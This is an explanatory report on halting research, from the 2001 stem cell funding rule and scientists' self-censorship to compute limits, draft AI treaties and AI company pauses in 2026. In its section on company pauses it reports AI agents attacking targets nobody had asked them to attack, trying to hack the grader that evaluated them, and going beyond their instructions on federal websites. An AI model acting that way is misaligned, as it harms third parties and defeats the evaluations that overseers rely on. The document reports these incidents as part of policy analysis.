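In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists had to destroy embryos to get them, and Congress had barred federal funding for that. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund all of this work. President Obama lifted the rule in March 2009.

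The federal government had never funded such research, so calling this a restriction is slightly odd. But scientists had expected more funding, because the Clinton administration had issued guidelines in 2000 and invited proposals. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made those lines of little use for treating patients.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the rule prevented. They counted the later papers, from 1996 to 2007, that cited 16 early ones on human embryonic stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998, faced no special rule, and used such different techniques that laboratories couldn't easily switch between the two. Because they compared Americans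 with foreigners in both fields, a general decline in America's share of world science shouldn't distort the result.

Furman and colleagues concluded that American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% short of the expected level, with most of the loss between 2001 and 2003. They also tried two other comparisons, which give smaller estimates:

| Period | Compared with RNA interference | Compared with papers in the same journals | Compared with other stem cell research |
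|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% | −37% | −28%, not significant |
| 2002–2003 | −59% | −46% | −36% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% | −23% | +5%, not significant |

They distrust the estimate in the last column because scientists could easily move from human embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. But such moves would have made the shortfall look larger, and this estimate is smaller than the main one. Either the rule also discouraged related stem cell research, or the United States was falling behind in stem cells for some other reason. If the second explanation is right, the main estimate is too high.

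The rule, announced in August 2001, also came too late to explain most of that year's shortfall, because research typically takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put proposals submitted under Clinton on hold. Scientists may have reacted as much to the fear of a ban as to the rule itself.

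By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although the rule was still in force. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards. Rich universities could replace the federal money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State funding came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to pay for research projects, New Jersey, began in December 2005.

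### Where the research moved

The rule looks less harmful over a longer period. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by the end of 2010. American authors contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference, and the study found no significant effect on the total amount of American work.

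The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so an early shortfall barely affects a total that runs to 2010. That total also includes papers published after Obama lifted the rule.

The rule seems to have changed where people did the research more than how much they did. The number of papers rose sharply from about 2007 in the five states that began funding the research in 2005 and 2006, and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American papers. Americans also worked with scientists in countries with permissive laws 3.9 times as often as with scientists in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

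Foreign scientists may have seen American reluctance as an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues quote an interviewer who heard from researchers in China, India and Brazil that it gave them a real chance to make a difference. If so, part of the gap that Furman and colleagues measured came from an increase in foreign research rather than a decline in American research.

The rule did reduce the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American scientists' performance in creating new cell lines fell by about 6% relative to their other embryonic stem cell research. Creating lines made up less than a tenth of papers in the field, so the decline hardly affected the field's total.

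Countries with tighter restrictions had much larger gaps between their shares of restricted and unrestricted research. Ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, had laws or strong cultural norms against research on human embryonic stem cells. Authors there contributed to 11% of papers on these cells, but 28% of papers on other stem cells over the same years. This suggests that a legal ban reduces research more than a limit on federal money does. But countries probably pass such laws where the research is unpopular, so fewer scientists there may have wanted to do it even without a ban.

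### Effects on companies

The rule didn't apply to companies that used their own money. Huang and Jong (2014) argue in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* that it hurt them anyway, because they depend on universities for ideas, advice and trained staff. American companies moved 26 new cell therapies into trials in 2002 but only 10 in 2005, while foreign companies went from 5 to 24. American companies were ahead again by 2006. The share of cell therapy deals that involved American universities also fell, from 16% in 1998–2000 to 10% in 2001–2003, before recovering.

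American projects that companies started in 2001–2003 also failed more often than foreign ones (92% against 85%). The gap is statistically significant in Huang and Jong's fullest model, but the comparison covers only 52 American and 27 foreign projects. If the American projects had failed at the foreign rate, about four more would have survived.

The link to the rule is also weaker than in the studies of academic papers. Cell therapy includes treatments made from adult cells, which the rule didn't restrict, and embryonic cells were only a small part of stem cell research. The fall in new American projects came years after the announcement, and investors had other reasons to be cautious after the stock market crash of 2000. Still, a rule can harm a company's research even if it doesn't restrict the company.

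It is harder to say whether the rule delayed the science worldwide. Furman and colleagues found no significant change outside the United States relative to RNA interference, but the margin of error for 2002 and 2003 ranges from a fall of more than 40% to a doubling. If foreign laboratories made up for the missing American work, the rule delayed American scientists without delaying the capability. The same doubt applies to the 2014 US funding pause on virus research.

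### What publication counts miss

Counting papers works reasonably well for university biologists, who need to publish to get jobs and grants. It works badly for companies, which may keep results secret, and for hidden weapons programmes like the Soviet one.

Paper counts are least reliable for the research that people most want to halt. Papers on a dangerous line of work disappear whether scientists stop the work or continue it in secret, so a count can't distinguish the two. A count can also miss a change in direction. Furman and colleagues followed only work that cited 16 particular papers, so a scientist who found an entirely new route to the same result might not appear in their data.

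### After a restriction ends

American stem cell researchers found other funding and caught up while the rule was still in force, so their case doesn't show what happens when a restriction ends. Some opponents of pausing AI expect a burst of progress when a pause ends, because developers would start using the better chips made in the meantime (a "compute overhang").

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. To qualify, a technology had to improve steadily, pause for a reason outside the field, and then improve faster than before because its main input had kept getting better.

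Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the earlier trend. Even this example is doubtful, because so few people were trying to break the record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

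Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but this was because engineers had exhausted one design and needed time to invent the next. American Prohibition is closer to a real test of whether progress speeds up after a ban ends, since the government banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. Nobody has found good data on the cost of making alcohol before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

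AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as they did after the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. Investors lose interest, and skilled people find other work. Inputs such as AI chips may also improve more slowly if one of their main buyers stops buying.

These are good reasons not to assume that a burst of progress will follow a pause. But the search finding only one burst is weak evidence that it won't, because governments have seldom banned a fast-improving technology and then completely lifted the ban.

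There is better evidence that skilled people leave. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines laboratories whose main NIH grants ran out before the renewal money arrived. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but more than a fifth of the renewals came over 30 days late. The paper uses tax records to compare people in these laboratories with people in similar ones that were paid on time.

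In laboratories with only one such grant, a funding gap raised the chance that a staff member stopped working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. Most of those who stopped published far less or nothing, and about half seem to have left the country. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers fared worst, while professors kept their jobs. Affected staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. One laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came.

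Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, and laboratories with several grants lost no additional staff. People therefore seem to leave more because they miss a salary and don't know whether it will return than because of how long the interruption lasts. A pause during which staff were still paid to do other work might avoid most of this loss. If the aim is to make a capability harder to recover, even a short interruption in pay could help, though it would hurt the most junior people.

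### Changing the subject

Scientists can also respond to pressure by continuing to work but changing what they write about. In early 2025, American newspapers reported that federal agencies were screening grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, used the published list of 197 terms to test whether economists changed what they wrote. They collected 28,081 working papers, which economists post before journal review, and compared authors at universities that rely heavily on federal research money with authors at other American universities.

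Many of the listed words also have technical meanings in economics. "Equity", for example, can mean shares in a company. The researchers therefore used an AI model to find abstracts that used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment. About 11% of all the papers did. After the policy change, that percentage fell by about 2.7 points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. The researchers found no clear difference in how many papers the economists wrote, so the pressure seems to have affected their choice of topics more than the number of papers.

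No rule banned these words from working papers, and few of the economists had federal grants. Use of the words fell by a similar amount when the researchers excluded papers that acknowledged federal money. The researchers think self-censorship explains the fall better than cancelled grants do, perhaps because people feared for their universities.

Some of the change may be only in vocabulary. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of the three subjects, but that part isn't statistically significant on its own. For the environment, economists at the more dependent universities used fewer of the listed words without clearly writing less about the subject. The overall result also becomes small and statistically insignificant if the researchers classify each author by that author's university instead of by where most of the team works. These results are reasonable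 evidence that some economists became more careful, but they don't show that those economists abandoned a field.

### Why scientists avoid topics

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) examines researchers caught up in a political dispute over NIH grants, most of which funded work on sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV. In July 2003 the House of Representatives came within two votes of cancelling five grants. A conservative lobbying group then drew up a list of more than 250 others, which reached NIH by accident. NIH reviewed and defended all the grants and withdrew none.

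Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and later surveyed the whole group, of whom 82 replied. Half of those who replied said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About a quarter avoided certain topics altogether, including abortion, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents, and 17% had dropped a study or chosen not to renew one. Four had changed jobs; one of them left the country and another left academic research. About a tenth felt only pride at being on the list, though even scientists who said it had strengthened their resolve censored themselves.

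Kempner calls this kind of pressure an "informal constraint", and it can affect work that no law covers. The 2001 stem cell rule specified which cells scientists could study with federal money. Hostile politicians don't specify what is off limits, so cautious scientists have to guess what will offend and avoid anything close to it. Scientists also have to keep applying to the same funder. All but eight of the 82 had sent NIH another proposal, and NIH staff often advised them to change their wording.

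Researchers in other fields report similar fears. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* concerns NIH's investigations of scientists with ties to China. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said their research had suffered, though only two had lost NIH funding for several years. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* describes a survey of 470 professors. Those with tenure reported as much self-censorship as those without, and as much fear of the consequences, including dismissal, despite their legal protection against being fired.

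Informal pressure is attractive to anyone planning a halt because it can work without a vote or an inspector, but no one can aim it precisely or has the authority to end it. Kempner's respondents were still avoiding topics two to three years after NIH had cleared their grants. The psychologists who felt surest that a taboo claim was true also reported the most self-censorship, which could make a field look more united than it is, the danger Mill saw in silencing opinions.

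Interviews and surveys also have weaknesses. People may misremember why they dropped a project, blame politics for ending a study that was failing anyway, or hide a decision that embarrasses them. Those with a grievance may be more likely to reply. Nearly half of the scientists Kempner approached didn't answer the survey, and if none of them had dropped a study, the share of all those approached who had would be about 9% instead of 17%. She also had no comparison group of scientists unaffected by the dispute. Her results show how pressure can work, but they don't establish how much research it prevented or whether a law would have prevented more.

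### What experts say about a moratorium on digital minds

Surveys can also measure opinion on halting a technology that does not yet exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience, which might be able to suffer. Respondents rated a moratorium on creating such systems until 2040 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median of the 65 answers was 5, and eight people rated the moratorium as bad.

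Supporters said that a moratorium would give people time to work out how to treat digital minds, and that little would be lost because AI without consciousness could continue to improve. Opponents feared that computing power would build up in the meantime, so that huge numbers of digital minds might appear at once when the moratorium ended. They also worried that the moratorium would become permanent, or that the work would continue in secret.

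Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore whether anyone could enforce the moratorium, so the answers concern only whether it is desirable. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important, so it is a poor guide to expert opinion in general and, unlike a poll, no guide to public opinion.

Participants weren't sure what the moratorium would cover. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a computer system is conscious, so a developer could break the moratorium without knowing it. Some participants wondered whether it would require a much broader pause on AI. The median participant put the chance that anyone will have created a digital mind by 2040 at 40%. On that estimate, the moratorium would more likely than not forbid something that nobody would have achieved by then even without it.

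## Technical studies of whether AI development can be halted

Unlike a moratorium on digital minds, most plans for halting frontier AI would limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and training compute. These limits become less effective as developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

### What developers need

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), computing power, better algorithms and data drive progress in frontier AI. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers also need large data centres to house their chips, and researchers with rare skills.

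New chips are the easiest of these to count, because so few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips. Chips already sold are harder to trace, though most of their computing power is in large data centres whose electricity use is hard to hide.

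Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend on who is counted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions know the basics. The head of one Amazon laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the money to build a frontier model. Algorithms are the hardest input to observe from outside, because a new method may be small enough for one person to remember.

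Peter Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. This makes the development of frontier AI easier to restrict than its use, contrary to the common claim that governments can restrict only the use of a technology. Training takes a building full of traceable chips, while anyone with a copy of the finished model and a few chips can use it in private.

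### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building it. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The rules for a new model would depend on its training compute:

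| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to agree |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is below what some developers had used by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them much further.

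Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move it to a monitored site. At their rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$. Secretly training a forbidden model on the largest cluster that can legally go unmonitored would therefore take years.

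Inspectors would continuously check what registered chips were doing. Members could also request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but these inspections would need the consensus of a council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. Under the draft, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Much of the checking between them would then depend on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom other members would offer asylum. Against a country that kept working towards superintelligence, members could use sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

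The treaty would also restrict the design of better AI chips, work on spreading training across many small sites, and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

#### How long it would last

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the treaty and expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. Such conditions make the halt a pause, but the draft treaty doesn't set them. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.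 The right to withdraw would therefore be of very little use to a country that wanted to build advanced AI.

Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found none that states criteria for ending the treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the restrictions to lapse could spend the time preparing to race. Finke would also let countries leave on only four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

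The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes, includes a much shorter pause. The United States and China would stop in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop once dangerous systems exist, because governments would then have to control the use of those systems as well as training.

### The "Pause Button"

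*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments temporarily stop AI training above a threshold. Some controls would be built into the chips, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence that expires. Others would track chips from factory to user, require sellers to identify their customers, or limit exports and production. Many of these ideas come from earlier work at MIRI. One author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, which concedes that neither the political will nor all the technology exists yet.

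Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal differs from the MIRI agreement mainly in how it deals with better algorithms. Experts would lower the threshold whenever tests show that developers can reach the same performance with less computing power. This avoids policing research, but each reduction brings smaller clusters within the rules. If governments started at $10^{25}$ operations, a figure that often appears in regulatory proposals, and lowered the threshold threefold a year, it would fall to $10^{22}$ after 6.3 years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in a week. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

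### How long a fixed limit would hold

The speed at which algorithms improve therefore largely determines how long a limit on training compute can work. If a dangerous model now needs $R$ times the permitted amount, and better methods divide that requirement by $g$ each year, the limit holds for

$$T=\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years. Suppose that $R$ is 100. If $g$ is 3, the limit holds for about 4.2 years, and if $g$ is 60, for about 1.1 years.

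Studies of real models have put the yearly rate of algorithmic progress at anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the threefold figure from an older study of models released between 2012 and 2023. For 2023 to 2025, it finds a median of sixteenfold, or sixtyfold when some levels of capability are given more weight than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

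| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source | Time until a 100-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Older study cited by MIRI | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 1.1 years |

The sixtyfold rate is probably too high for this purpose. It measures how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached, which they can do partly by training on the leader's outputs. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, a model trained this way kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the computing power. During a successful halt, nobody would have a dangerous model to copy. A commenter on the full post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argued that the figure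 was too high even for catching up. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was lower, at twentyfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

The other estimates are also uncertain, because developers often keep secret how much compute they use for training and may tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

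Some algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that new methods save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the gain for very small models could be as low as 20-fold. A cap might therefore slow progress by keeping developers from the scale at which their methods work best. MIRI's proposed limit of $10^{24}$ operations probably wouldn't slow progress much in this way, because it still allows very large training runs, about 100 million times bigger than the small ones in that comparison.

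Unmonitored clusters would also become more dangerous as training became more efficient. If training a dangerous model now takes $10^{26}$ operations, or 100 times MIRI's limit, 16 H100s would need about 200 years to do it. If the requirement fell 10,000-fold, they would need about a week. That fall would take 8.4 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, or 2.2 years if it improved sixtyfold.

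### Why a long halt has to reach research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because of these calculations, although they call this "normally a bad idea". At most of the estimated rates of progress, a limit on computing power gives governments only a few years, and Finke agrees that it would not pause progress by itself. An unexpected discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have delivered about two years' worth of ordinary progress at once.

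Limiting chips more tightly wouldn't stop the research either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements in the training of two leading models. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving.

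*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) notes, however, that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need enough chips to attract attention. Among the improvements in Barnett's study that needed substantial computing power, the amount needed doubled each year. Researchers working in secret might find promising methods without being able to tell which ones were worth using.

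Checking research is still much harder than checking chips. Inspectors can compare a chip cluster's electricity use with its owner's declaration, but experiments in a forbidden field can look like those in a permitted one. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. For companies that declare their work, Scher favours software that reads their code and alerts a human only when something looks forbidden. Several of the measures need years of development, and Scher is uncertain how well research restrictions could be verified.

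A ban could be useful even if some research continued. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and the logarithm of the yearly improvement fell in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement would become about 1.12-fold, and the 100-fold margin would last 42 years instead of 4.2. A sixtyfold improvement would become 1.5-fold, and the margin would last 11 years. These estimates are probably too optimistic, since the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first, but they show why research restrictions matter so much for a halt meant to last decades.

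The calculation assumes that the researchers are people. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, not recruits. But governments could monitor AI systems doing research more closely than human researchers without violating anyone's privacy.

### How governments could lose the option to stop

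In August 2026 Barnett asked what could leave governments unable to stop AI development even if they all wanted to. The analysis rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to undo:

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; a new approach that needs far less computing power; the training or release of a dangerous model; the release of models that can operate without people |
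| Difficult | The spread of chips; more countries able to make them; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

The rating for chips is debatable. In the table, Barnett calls their spread difficult to reverse, but elsewhere says that wide proliferation might be "effectively irreversible". Chips become obsolete and, unlike better algorithms, wear out. This is a reason to prefer the milder rating, provided that governments control the supply of new chips.

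A dangerous model might be impossible to get rid of even if it has never been released. The files for a leading openly available model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. A government could order a company to delete a model, but it could not reliably prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Both governments would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, including on small clusters that would otherwise be exempt.

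Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, as any model that could substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Models already help with AI research, so whether dangerous models already exist depends on what counts as substantial help. If they do, training limits alone are already too late by Barnett's standard.

Political support for a halt could disappear without any technical change. People may come to rely on AI at work or as a companion, investors will have spent heavily in the expectation of further progress, and companies will lobby against restrictions. Barnett thinks dependence would be hard to undo but companies' influence could be reversed. Job losses or misuse of AI could also push public opinion toward restrictions. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for agreement between rival governments, since the United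 States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under them despite deep distrust.

Barnett argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so governments should prepare early. They could track chips, keep production concentrated, develop monitoring technology and require companies to report what their models can do. These measures would not themselves halt development, and Barnett argues that even pacing it, as some AI companies have proposed, would require many of them. Such preparations fit Gilabert's idea of a duty to expand what one will be able to do later. But if nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, governments can't use uncertainty about it to decide when to move from preparing for a halt to imposing one.

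### Measurements and judgements

Several of these researchers want a halt. Scher, Barnett and their colleagues work for an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and a campaigner co-wrote the "Pause Button" proposal. This is a reason to separate their measurements from their views, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

Anyone can check the speed of an H100, the number of companies that make advanced chips and the size of a model's files, but the rates of algorithmic progress are estimates from incomplete data. Epoch AI, which isn't campaigning for a halt, also thinks progress is fast, and that makes the basic problem more credible than any single number. Barnett's result about the 36 improvements can be partly checked because it uses a defined list, but the computing power behind many of them had to be estimated, and the list omits everything the companies kept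 secret.

The most important claims in these studies are judgements. Scher and colleagues think that models trained with fewer than $10^{24}$ operations are safe with 2025 algorithms, that alignment may take decades, and that China and the United States could bring nearly every other country into a treaty. No experiment supports the last two claims. Barnett's ratings of reversibility and Scher's estimate of how far a ban would reduce research are also informed opinion. The hundredfold margin in the calculations above is an assumption, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

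### Objections

Research restrictions would require governments to monitor people as well as machines. Among the ways to do this, Scher lists monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Inspectors who read researchers' files would learn much more about people's private thoughts than the American inspectors who have worked full-time at nuclear power plants since 1978, an example that supporters of the treaty cite.

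The MIRI draft would also forbid members from allowing anyone to teach or publish prohibited research. In the United States this could conflict with the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues cite the American rule that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, but acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional. Officials could also change the definition of restricted research at short notice. The scientists Kempner studied avoided topics that nobody had banned, and AI researchers whose work is close to a definition that could change would probably do the same.

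A treaty led by two countries would concentrate power in their hands. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear policy, some of which compare controlling chips with controlling the materials for nuclear bombs. One criticism is that a club of advanced states would deepen global inequality. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That would concentrate power far more than a treaty would, but the comparison depends on their view that companies will soon build superintelligence and that somebody might be able to control it.

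Secret state programmes are a more practical worry. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. Armed forces may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier for states to accept but gives them less reason to trust that others are complying. An AI project might need far fewer people than the germ weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid. Even if a secret project had few chips at first, the time available to respond to it could shrink as computing power grew, as it does in Gan's model.

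A halt would also mean giving up benefits, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Their exemption for research on particular uses would preserve some of these benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general-purpose models. A halt of several decades would be longer than any wait in Bostrom's examples, though about as long as the one in Binder's model.

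## What AI companies and governments have done about slowing down, 2023 to 2026

No government has imposed the limits on chips and research that Scher and colleagues want. But in 2026 AI companies stopped some of their own work, usually for a few weeks, while governments mostly asked them for testing and disclosure.

### What companies stopped

No general pause followed the open letter of March 2023. That September, Anthropic published a policy in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. An actualist would say that a company expecting to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly, but withdrawing it gives rivals one less reason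 to hold back.

OpenAI halted training twice in three months. The first halt came in July 2026, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. The second halt came in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just disclosed several incidents in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. In one, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

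OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 23 October it said it had restarted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and internal use of its most advanced systems. By then it had tightened security and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The halt, which lasted about four weeks, was a real pause with a condition for ending it, but OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had been met, as the flu researchers did in 2013.

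Days into the second halt, OpenAI presented a large set of new products at its developer conference (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company had stopped part of its development while continuing deployment, contrary to the common claim that only the use of a technology can be restricted.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. He called six weeks "substantial" in a race where American companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese ones.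 Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have considered the delay a serious loss.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that when Anthropic finishes a model that is ahead of the existing frontier, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help with research on more capable successors. Parekh also reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them as easily as it dropped its earlier commitments.

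### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic had already tried restricting a model's release in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though how much it helped people find them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

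The public therefore waited about two months. The restriction gave defenders time to fix their software before attackers had the same tool. This was a sensible use of the time and required no agreement with rivals, but it would have achieved much less if a competitor had released an equally capable model in May. The restriction didn't delay the capability, because Anthropic had it throughout, continued development, and released the stronger Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

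A restriction on release also does not limit what models do before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while still being graded, and the company responded by changing how it trains models. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. Because the two companies made the discovery separately, neither could have kept it secret by staying silent alone.

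### How much time the steps buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be delayed if companies had to wait before using each new AI model for AI research. It uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days.

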